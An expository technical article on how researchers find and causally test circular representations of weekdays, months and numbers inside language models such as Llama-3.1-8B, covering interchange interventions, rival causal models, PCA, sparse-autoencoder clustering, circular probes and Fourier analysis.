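# Causal interventions on cyclic number representations in language models

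## Circles that stand for numbers, and what it means for a model to use one

A cyclic number representation is an arrangement inside a neural network in which numbers, or things that people number, lie on a circle, so that December is next to January and a last digit of 9 is next to 0. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months in their proper order on circles inside two large language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Finding a circle does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions. They pause the model partway through a calculation, change the part of its internal state that forms the circle, let the calculation continue, and compare the output with the ordinary one. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer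 trained networks into algorithms a person can follow.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, is a fairly standard one, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 128,000. It turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

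Information passes from one token to another only through attention. Each layer has 32 attention heads. A head computes weights for the current token and the tokens before it, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. In the question "What month is six months after August?", "six" and "August" start out in separate vectors, so attention has to bring information about both into one vector before the model can add them.

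The MLP works on each token's vector by itself. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in this model. A simple neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It then adds that multiple of a fixed output vector back to the token's vector. (Llama's neurons take two weighted sums and multiply them together, after a nonlinear function has acted on one of them.)

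Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Unless stated otherwise, "activation" means this vector at one token after one layer.

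After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for each of the 128,000 tokens, and the softmax function turns these into next-token probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that any logit can be split into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLPs because the final vector is a sum.

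An activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and the dot product of the activation with the arrow measures how far the activation extends along it. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions; two of them span a plane. The 4,096 coordinates have no special status in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The direction for a quantity may therefore mix thousands of coordinates, so researchers have to search for it. Once they have found a plane, they can move the activation within it without changing the other 4,094 dimensions.

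### Putting a number on a circle

Take a whole number n and a period T, the number of steps after which the circle closes. The cyclic representation of n is the point

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T).

A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees, less any full turns. Researchers call the point's two coordinates a Fourier feature, after the mathematics that builds functions out of sines and cosines. Inside a model, the two coordinates correspond to two directions in the residual stream.

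A single direction is not enough to represent a number's position on a circle. On a circle of period 12, the number 2 sits at 60° and the number 10 at 300°. Both angles have a cosine of 0.5, and only their sines differ. Engels and colleagues describe such features as not one-dimensional because, although the circle lies in an ordinary flat subspace, no single direction in that subspace contains the whole circle.

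Six months after August is month 14, if January is 1, and month 14 is February. On a circle of period 12 each step covers 30°, so 14 steps make 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more. February itself, month 2, is also at 60°. Other periods give other angles:

| Period T | Degrees per step | Angle of 2 | Angle of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 30° | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 36° | 72° | 144° |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 288° |
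| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0° |

On a circle of period 12, the numbers 2 and 14 share the same point. That point is enough to identify the month, but it doesn't show whether the pre-modulo sum, the result of ordinary addition before wrapping round, was 2 or 14. On a circle of period 10, position depends on the last digit, so 2 is at 72° and 14 is at 144°. A circle of period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers.

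A number's remainders for several periods can together identify it. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees exactly one such number below the product of the divisors when no two divisors share a factor greater than 1. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that small networks learn an approximate version of this scheme in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

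Periods 2, 5 and 10 do less well, because 2 and 5 both divide 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 coincide on all three circles, and only a longer period separates them. At period 100, they sit at 14.4°, 50.4° and 86.4°. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could confuse them, and the circle gives only a number's rough size. The short periods help find the exact last digit because they space neighbouring numbers further apart, by 180° on the period-2 circle.

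### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

The idea that a network might calculate with such circles came from transformers much smaller than language models, trained only on modular addition. Given a and b, the network had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Researchers studied these networks because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but starts to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the learned embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most, at several stages of training. They saw an ordered structure emerge as the network began to generalise, and in modular addition this structure was a circle.

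Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what one such network did with its circles. It had a single layer and p = 113, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. The algorithm they described later got the name "clock". Its first step places a and b on a circle. Its second finds the point for a + b through the angle-addition formulas, where w is the angle of one step:

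cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For months, w is 30°. August (8) is at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which is the point at 60°, February. The calculation never produces the number 14, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle.

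In the last step, each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. February scores 1, January and March 0.87, and August −1. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network therefore ran the calculation on five circles at once, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. The five scores all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues found that removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

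The formulas multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can compute these products because its weights depend on the input and multiply other parts of the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when attention can't do this. They trained two kinds of one-layer network with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which can only blend the two inputs in fixed proportions. Both kinds represented their inputs as points on circles. They proposed that the network with constant attention uses a different algorithm, the "pizza", which works with the midpoint between the points for a and b, inside the circle.

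On the twelve-month dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies along 210°. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, along 30°. All three pairs add up to 14, and their midpoints fall on one straight line through the centre. Every answer has such a line, and the points nearer to it than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the dial. Finding the right slice requires something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily, but no multiplication.

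On a single circle, the pizza method can't distinguish between sums whose inputs sit on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The pizza's scores include a factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, that shrinks to zero as the inputs move to opposite sides, while the clock's scores have no such factor. Zhong and colleagues looked for this difference by keeping only some of each network's circles. The network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, and its failures occurred at particular values of a − b. The ordinary network got 100% with three.

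Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. They found the same filled disc of midpoints in the supposed clock as in the pizza, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues treat clock and pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on modular multiplication, still describes learned addition as composing rotations on a circle, citing Nanda and colleagues. The researchers agree that the embeddings contain circles but still disagree about what the network does next, even though they can inspect every weight of a one-layer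 network.

### Three questions about a circle

Researchers who find months arranged in a circle in a language model's activations might make any of three claims. The weakest is that the month's number can be read from the activation. A stronger claim is that the model's output depends on the part of the activation that contains the circle. The strongest is that the model computes by rotating the circle. Each stronger claim needs additional evidence.

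Researchers can show that a number is readable without altering the model, because the claim concerns only the model's activations. They run the model on many prompts, record the activations and fit a probe, a simple function that predicts the cosine and sine of the number's angle from them. If the probe also works on prompts it was not fitted to, the number is readable.

Information that can be read from a model's activations may still have no effect on later layers. A later layer takes dot products of the residual stream with particular vectors, and if the plane of the circle is perpendicular to all of them, the layer's output is the same wherever the activation sits on the circle. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to discard directions along which activations vary without affecting later layers.

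The small networks have some circles in their embeddings that they make little use of. Nanda's network had six strong frequencies in its embeddings, but its later parts made significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles clearly visible in the embeddings of their pizza network, but these alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main ones. In both cases, a plot of the embeddings would have shown all the circles but not which ones mattered.

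Researchers cannot tell which parts of an activation the later layers use just by recording more prompts, because those parts vary together. When the prompt contains "August", the activation may hold a point on a circle, some trace of the word itself and perhaps the number 8, all equally correlated with the answer. An intervention breaks this correlation. Researchers can move the point on the circle to October's position and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then answers "six months after August" with April instead of February, its output depends on the circle.

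Even that result does not show that the model rotates the circle. A model would answer April if it rotated the circle by six months, used a memorised table of months and offsets, or converted October to 10, added 6 to get 16 and wrapped round to 4. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers need an internal quantity that differs between them, such as the sum before wrapping. For "six months after August", rotation at period 12 goes directly to 60°, which represents both 2 and 14, whereas ordinary addition first produces a 14 that is distinct from 2.

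Even if researchers can read a 14 inside the model, the model might not use that either. To find out, they have to overwrite it with another sum and check whether the month in the answer changes to match. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) opens with the general question, "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?" The paper's answer for Llama-3.1-8B is no, because the model represents months on a circle but adds in base 10.

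## Choosing tasks, prompt pairs and rival hypotheses

A test of how a language model adds months must include prompts for which rotation and ordinary addition would produce different outputs. Researchers therefore write down the rival explanations before choosing prompts.

### The tasks

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three calendar and clock tasks, with plain addition for comparison:

| Task | Example | Offsets | Prompts | Accuracy |
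| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | What day is three days after Friday? | one to fourteen | 98 | 71.4% |
| Months | What month is six months after August? | one to twenty-four | 288 | 65.3% |
| Hours | In 24-hour time, it is now 13:00. What time will it be in four hours? | one to forty-eight | 1,152 | 70.8% |
| Addition | 6+8= | both numbers from 1 to 100 | 10,000 | 97.2% |

A calendar question has an input concept (August), an offset (six) and an output concept (February). Each question ends with a cue for the answer, so the model's next token should be the weekday, month or hour.

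The offsets cover two full cycles, so the same starting month can lead to the same answer through different sums. Six and eighteen months after August are both February, but the sums before the modulo step are 14 and 26. Plain addition serves as a control because it has no cycle, so a mechanism that the model uses for all four tasks cannot depend on a period of 7, 12 or 24.

### Three rival causal models

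A causal model is a small explicit algorithm with named variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes. Researchers can intervene on it as they do on the network, by setting one variable to a new value, recomputing everything that depends on it, and reading the new output. Each model below takes the input concept C_in and the offset N and produces the output concept C_out.

In the rotation model, the intermediate variables are angles on a circle with the concept's own period T, which is 12 for months. K is the input concept's number, so August has K = 8:

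θ_in = 360K/T

θ_out = θ_in + 360N/T, less any full turns

C_out = the concept at angle θ_out

For six months after August, θ_out is 60°, the position of February.

The add-then-reduce model, which Feucht and colleagues proposed, has a variable S for the sum and a variable B for the length of the cycle:

S = K + N

C_out = the concept with number S mod B

Here S is 14, B is 12 and the remainder is 2, so the answer is again February. A remainder of 0 stands for December. For plain addition they set B to infinity, which leaves the sum unchanged. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a blog post from Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, gives a reason to expect models to use numbers as an intermediate step. A network has a limited number of parameters, so training favours reusing one adder for several tasks over building a separate one for each.

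The third model has no single calculation. In its simplest form it is a memorised table with 288 entries, one for each months prompt. A less extreme version has many variables, H_1, H_2 and so on, each of which switches on when the prompt fits some pattern and raises the scores of certain answers. C_out is the answer with the highest total. For example, one variable might raise the scores of all even-numbered months when the prompt has an even-numbered month and an even offset, and another might raise January, February and March when the prompt is August plus five, six or seven. Both switch on for August plus six. Neither can pick out the answer alone, but February is the only month that both raise.

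Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, proposed this kind of account for ordinary arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and other models, and called it a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) lists such heuristics alongside the clock and the pizza as competing accounts of how transformers add.

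The bag-of-heuristics and add-then-reduce accounts can both be true. If enough rules about sums together favour 14, the network has computed 14, even though no single neuron did the addition. The accounts conflict only if the rules are specific to months and produce a month without first computing the sum.

### Prompt pairs that separate the rivals

An interchange intervention uses two prompts, an original and a counterfactual. Researchers run the language model on the original prompt but replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run on the counterfactual prompt. They make the same replacement in each causal model and compare its predicted output with the language model's actual output.

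Take "six months after August" as the counterfactual prompt, and suppose that the researchers copy over the result of the calculation: θ_out in the rotation model, S in add-then-reduce. The predictions depend on the original prompt:

| Original prompt | Answer without patching | Rotation predicts | Add-then-reduce predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What month is two months after April? | June | February | February |
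| 3+4= | 7 | no 14 (perhaps 2, or still 7) | 14 |

If the model answers February to the months question, the patch has transferred the result. That would be worth knowing, but it would not favour either account, because both predict February, as does a memorised table. Running more pairs of this kind would not help researchers choose between the rivals.

The sum is more informative. An angle of 60° contains no trace of 14, so if only the angle has moved, the model has no way to produce 14 except by accident. The rotation model doesn't say what it would produce instead, because later layers that expect a number might do anything with a position on a circle of months. Researchers can avoid this vagueness by using several counterfactual prompts with the same answer. One month after January, six months after August and eighteen months after August all put θ_out at 60°, so the rotation model predicts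 the same output for all three, whatever it is. Add-then-reduce predicts 2, 14 and 26. (Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test, and the results favoured add-then-reduce.)

The 14 is evidence only if the patch carries the result and not the two inputs. If the patch also carries traces of "six" and "August", later layers could add them again, since the new prompt requires addition.

Some prompt pairs fail to distinguish the rival hypotheses for less obvious reasons. The question "What month is three months after January?" has a sum of 4 (1 + 3), and its answer, April, is also month 4. Patching from this question into "3+4=" could produce a 4 under either account, so the counterfactual question has to wrap past December. A pair also fails if both prompts have the same answer, because the output will match the prediction even if the patch does nothing.

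Patching only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. The output would be April if the patch moved the whole answer, and June if it moved nothing, so this pair is a good test of whether the researchers have isolated the starting month. But all three causal models predict December, so a successful patch shows where the month is represented, not how the model adds. The pair would be even weaker if both prompts had an offset of six, because moving the month and moving the whole answer would both give April.

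### Scoring a causal model

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. Suppose researchers patch activations from ten questions about months into "3+4=". Three of the questions don't wrap past December and seven do. Suppose the model then outputs the pre-modulo sum for all three that don't wrap and for five that do, but still outputs 7 for the other two, whose answers are March and May.

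Add-then-reduce predicted eight of the ten outputs, so its IIA is 80%. Assuming the network would read the angle as a month number from 1 to 12, the rotation model predicted only the three outputs from questions that don't wrap, so its IIA is 30%. If the researchers had used only those three questions, both models would have scored 100%.

An IIA is specific to one causal model and one set of pairs, and a high value means little without the score of a rival causal model for comparison. It should also be compared with the score of a patch that has no effect. If researchers drew pairs at random from all 288 months prompts, one pair in twelve would share an answer, so such a patch would score about 8%.

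### What the model's mistakes suggest

Before altering the model, researchers can look for clues in its ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55.0% of those that wrap past December. Its accuracy was 68.1% on questions that wrap once and 30.8% on those that wrap twice.

The rotation model alone does not explain this. On a circle, adding four months is the same 120° turn from January as from November, and no month comes first. Feucht and colleagues concluded that the language model still somehow represents where the year starts and ends.

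Questions that wrap also tend to have longer offsets, however, and the model may simply be worse with those. The published percentages and prompt counts make it possible to work out the accuracy for questions that wrap but have an offset of no more than one cycle:

| Task | No wrapping | Wrapping, offset within one cycle | All wrapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 100% | 67% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 89% | 64.9% |
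| Hours | 100% | 94% | 60.6% |

Most of the deficit disappears for weekdays and hours, but a large gap remains for months. Even for months, though, the questions that wrap have a larger average offset (8.3) than the others (4.3). The evidence for a privileged starting point is therefore much stronger for months than for the other two tasks.

Feucht and colleagues also tested explicit modular arithmetic with 1,000 questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" Accuracy was low for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24. The model did worse on these questions than on the calendar questions, even when the sums covered the same range. It evidently doesn't have a general modular adder that it can apply to any question containing "mod". It might still have a modular adder for months, or it might fail on the explicit questions because it handles the notation badly.

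In earlier experiments, Engels and colleagues used the prompt "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and a similar one for months. Offsets went up to only seven days or twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the other days or months, even if an unrelated word scored higher still. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. Neither model did better than trivially on plain modular arithmetic prompts.

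Llama 3 8B made only one error on months, answering January for nine months after May, a question that wraps past December. It got the other 77 wrap-around questions right, while Llama-3.1-8B got about 52 of 78. The model, the wording and the scoring all differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters, but it does show that models in this family don't always do poorly on wrap-around questions.

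Of its 20 wrong weekday answers, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, including Thursday for one day after Tuesday, so these errors don't look like failed arithmetic. Mistral's month errors were more regular, with 17 of 19 exactly one month early. That pattern fits a rotation that stops slightly short and a sum that is too small by one equally well.

Behaviour can't show which method the model uses, because each method can explain the same mistakes with one extra assumption. Add-then-reduce does worse on wrap-around questions if the reduction step is unreliable. A memorised table does worse on them if questions that cross the new year are rarer in the training text, and a rotation can be less accurate for some inputs than for others. A perfect score wouldn't have identified the method either, since all three can give the right answer every time.

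### Choices that shape the result

Researchers usually keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues did so to reduce noise and to find only the components responsible for correct answers. Feucht and colleagues drew the 4,096 prompt pairs for each task in the same way. The filter makes patched outputs easier to interpret, because a wrong output can't be a mistake the model would have made anyway. But it also removes the most informative prompts. On the months task, it keeps all 66 questions that don't wrap but only 122 of the 222 that do, including 24 of the 78 that wrap twice. It also hides cases in which the model added correctly and went wrong afterwards.

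It is also convenient if each answer fits into a single token. Llama 3 8B has one token for each number from 0 to 1,000, so a single prediction contains the whole answer. Other models write numbers digit by digit, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) illustrates with 147 + 255. In such a model, the first prediction after a patch would show only the "1" of 14, which is also the first digit of 10 and 19. Results from Llama may therefore not carry over to models that build numbers from digits.

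Results from the hours task are harder to interpret because its answers are also numbers. If patching a sum of 14 into an hours prompt produces 14, the model may have converted the sum into a time or merely repeated it. A sum of 30 distinguishes the two, because converting it should give 06.

A mechanism found with one wording might apply only to that wording, so researchers hold back some templates and later test the mechanism on them. But the model's accuracy can drop sharply on new templates. Feucht and colleagues measured about 81% accuracy on months with their standard question and offsets up to twelve, 51% when they asked for the month of a birthday, and 19% when they asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. At 19%, only 27 of 144 prompts would pass a filter for correct answers. Weekday accuracy ranged from 41% to 95% across the new templates. A test on new wording can therefore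 fail because the model no longer does the task.

Finally, testing add-then-reduce requires knowing which number the model assigns to each concept. January is the obvious choice for 1, but calendars start the week on either Sunday or Monday. The choice doesn't affect the final weekday, but it changes the predicted sum. For three days after Friday, the sum is 8 if Monday is 1 and 9 if Sunday is 1.

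Feucht and colleagues assumed that Monday was 1 when they measured accuracy. Their patches between weekdays and sums fitted best with Monday as 5, while a different intervention worked most consistently with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Numbering Monday as 5 has some independent support, because it makes Tuesday 6, and the model's output vector for Tuesday is closest to the one for 16, which also ends in 6. They call the situation messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers weekdays. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results gives the hypothesis several chances to fit, so the weekday results are weaker evidence for add-then-reduce than the month results, where the numbering was fixed in advance.

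## Finding a circle in a model's activations

Searching for a circle starts with a table of activations from many prompts, usually taken at one layer and token position. Each prompt has one row, which contains 4,096 values for Llama-3.1-8B. Some search methods need only this table, while others also need the number in each prompt or the period of the circle. Methods that are given more information can detect fainter circles, but they can also more easily produce a circle that the model doesn't have.

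### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. Researchers subtract the average activation from every row and compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/m) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

where m is the number of prompts and xᵢ is the centred activation for prompt i. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The first component has the largest variance, the second has the largest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The dot products of each activation with two components give a point on a flat plot, which researchers colour by weekday or month and inspect.

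Evenly spaced points on a circle vary equally in every direction of its plane, so a clean circle takes up two principal components with nearly equal variance. The choice of axes within the plane is then arbitrary. Monday can appear anywhere on the plotted circle, and the week can run clockwise or anticlockwise, so only the order and spacing of the points are meaningful.

Engels and colleagues applied PCA to activations at the token of the input concept, such as "Monday" in "Two days from Monday is". The top two components showed a circle of weekdays at layer 30 of Mistral 7B and a circle of months at layer 5 of Llama 3 8B. Circles were visible at many layers but not all. The offset ("Two" in this example) comes before the concept, so attention can bring it into the weekday's vector, and it produced much of the other structure in the plots. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*,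 Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) reduced this kind of variation by writing prompts in which little changes except the concept. They saw weekdays in a cycle at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and colours on a curved surface with hue changing around it.

The circle sometimes appears in components after the first two. Engels and colleagues applied PCA to activations rebuilt from small groups of autoencoder features, a method described below, and the circle was usually clearest in components 2 and 3. The first component was an "intensity" direction. Points with higher intensity lay further from the centre of the circle, so the whole shape was closer to a cone than to a circle.

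Intensity is the first principal component when it spreads the points out more than the circle does. Suppose a point with strength s and angle θ sits at (s cos θ, s sin θ, hs). These points form a cone whose height is h times its radius. If s varies evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is h²/12 along the axis and 1/6 in each direction of the circle's plane, so intensity comes first whenever h is more than about 1.4. A plot of only the first two components would then show the cone from the side, as a triangle. Strength probably varies much less in calendar prompts with a fixed template, which would explain why the top two components can capture the circle there.

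PCA tends to miss a circle when something else in the activations varies more. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues saw no obvious circle for the answer in the top components at the final token, even at layers where the model had computed the answer. The activations there still encoded the input weekday and the offset. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the input weekday and offset, subtracted the prediction and applied PCA to what remained. At layer 25, this gave a very clear circle of answers.

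Subtracting the average effect of each input leaves the answer's circle intact. For any input weekday, the seven offsets from one to seven take the answer through each day of the week once, so the cosine and sine of its position on the circle average to zero. The same is true for any fixed offset across the seven input weekdays. But the researchers had to know what to subtract, so they were no longer relying only on the table.

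### Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of vectors from a large dictionary. The multiplier for each vector is never negative, and a penalty during training keeps most multipliers at zero.

Researchers can train an autoencoder on ordinary text without having weekdays in mind. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders, each with 65,536 dictionary elements, on more than a billion tokens. For GPT-2, they used an existing layer 7 autoencoder with about 25,000 elements.

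Two perpendicular vectors would be enough to describe a plane, but the penalty discourages using several elements for every point. An autoencoder with room to spare instead learns many elements that point in different directions around the circle. Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data. When they gave an autoencoder ten elements for a single circle, the elements spread out around it and only some were active at each point. Neighbouring elements point in similar directions, so it should be possible to find the group by comparing directions. Their procedure has three steps:

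1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of dictionary elements (the cosine of the angle between them) and group similar elements into clusters.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activations using only its elements, and skip any activation for which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a circle.

For GPT-2, they divided the elements into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. For Mistral, they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. Weekdays and months again formed circles. Some points fell between the named values, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between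 December and January. They found no other clear example in Mistral. They could also rank clusters automatically by scoring whether each shape splits into simpler parts.

The researchers found the plane from Mistral's weekday cluster using general text. When they projected ordinary layer 8 activations from the weekday questions into it, without the autoencoder, the weekdays also formed a circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it can't do the task. It answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

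The clusters depend on the similarity threshold. If it is too low, all the elements merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, each element ends up alone. A cosine threshold of 0.5 links elements within 60° of each other. Neighbours among seven elements spaced evenly round a flat circle are 51° apart and would stay linked, but with five elements they are 72° apart and would not. (On a cone the angles are smaller, because all the elements share a direction.) A threshold that finds the weekdays could therefore miss a circle of period 5 with one element per value.

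Bhalla and colleagues examined more generally whether autoencoders capture curved shapes. They distinguish two clean solutions. In one, the same small group of elements spans the whole shape and is active everywhere on it. In the other, which they call tiling, each element covers only a stretch of the curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a tiling in which ten elements cover a curve that represents a character count. Only two or three neighbouring elements are active at a time, and blending them closely reproduces 150 points on the curve, with slight kinks near the elements.

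Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mostly learn a mixture of the two solutions, with redundant elements for some parts of a shape and overly fine divisions of others. They call this dilution. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, a compact group captured the shapes best when about four elements were active at once. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups, and with more, the elements became less specific. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately while splitting a circle among elements that no clustering step would group together, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a search will find the circle.

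Bhalla and colleagues instead group elements by when they are active. They record each element as on or off for every input, then fit an Ising model to estimate how strongly each pair of elements tends to switch on together or exclude each other. Exclusion is useful evidence because two elements that cover opposite sides of a circle are never needed for the same point. On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes. On a language model, the method found some known shapes and some new ones. They conclude that similar directions, the criterion in the earlier work, may not be enough to identify a group. They also warn that elements that respond to several unrelated things make any such grouping unreliable.

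Even a successful cluster is ambiguous, because an arrangement of separate features can look like a continuous shape, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) warns. Twelve independent month features could form a ring if the features for months that often appear together had similar directions. A plot with one point per month would look the same for this ring as for a continuous circle.

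### Circular probes

When researchers already know the cycle, they can look for it directly with a circular probe, a linear probe for the cosine and sine of the concept's angle. Engels and colleagues first reduced each activation to its top five principal components and then chose the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P W xᵢ − (cos 2πnᵢ/T, sin 2πnᵢ/T)‖²

Here W is the 5 × 4,096 matrix of components, nᵢ is the number of the weekday or month in prompt i, and T is 7 for weekdays and 12 for months. This is ordinary least squares, so an exact formula gives the best P. Unlike PCA, the probe can find a circle that is tilted or spread over several of the five components.

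Reducing the dimension of the activations first guards against overfitting. The weekday task had only 49 prompts, and a linear function of 4,096 coordinates could almost certainly fit any 49 targets exactly, including weekdays in a random order.

Using five components doesn't remove the problem entirely, because there are only seven weekdays. If all prompts with the same weekday had the same activation, there would be only seven distinct points. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, where a linear function can map them to any targets exactly. With five dimensions, randomly scattered points would still give an average R² (the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts) of 5/6, or 0.83. For twelve months, the average is 5/11, or 0.45. Real activations also vary with the offset, which makes an accidental fit less likely, but a good fit to seven values means little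 until researchers compare it with a fit to shuffled labels. Testing on new prompts with the same seven weekdays wouldn't expose the problem, but leaving one weekday out of the fit and predicting its position would be a harder test.

Feucht and colleagues fitted such probes in Llama-3.1-8B. At the input concept's token, they recovered the circle at layers throughout the model. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the output concept until layers 22 to 25, although their patching experiments had shown that information about the answer emerges at that token at layer 18. They took this as a sign that the calculation at layer 18 doesn't use the circle of weekdays or months.

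These probes could use only the top five components, which weakens that inference. Plain PCA did not reveal Mistral's circle of answers until Engels and colleagues removed the effects of the inputs, so a circle in Llama could also lie outside the top five components at layer 18. The failed probes show only that the answer's circle is not prominent at that layer.

### Fourier analysis of embeddings and logits

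Researchers who study numbers often don't know the period in advance, or whether there is only one. The discrete Fourier transform tests many periods at once. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n and there are N numbers in order, it computes for every whole number k

F_k = Σ e(n) [cos(2πkn/N) − i sin(2πkn/N)]

The length of the vector F_k measures how strongly the embeddings vary with period N/k. A model that represents last digits should produce a peak at period 10.

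*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and single tokens for the numbers up to 520. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74% of unseen additions correctly. The researchers applied a Fourier transform to each coordinate of the number embeddings and combined the strength of each frequency across coordinates. They found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and similar peaks in the embeddings of other pre-trained models.

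A component with period 2.5 places consecutive whole numbers 144° apart, so 0 to 4 sit at 0°, 144°, 288°, 72° and 216°, and 5 returns to 0°. As with period 5, a number's position depends only on its remainder after dividing by 5, but the five points come in a different order around the circle. A period-2.5 component often accompanies a period-5 one when a pattern that repeats every five numbers isn't a pure sine wave.

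Zhou and colleagues applied the same analysis to the direct contribution of each attention block and MLP to the number logits, using prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93". The strongest short-period component of the MLP output at layer 33 had period 2, and it raised the logits of all even numbers, including the answer, 108. The attention output at layer 40 had its largest short-period components at periods 5 and 10. The sum of just the five strongest components of the final logits peaked at 108.

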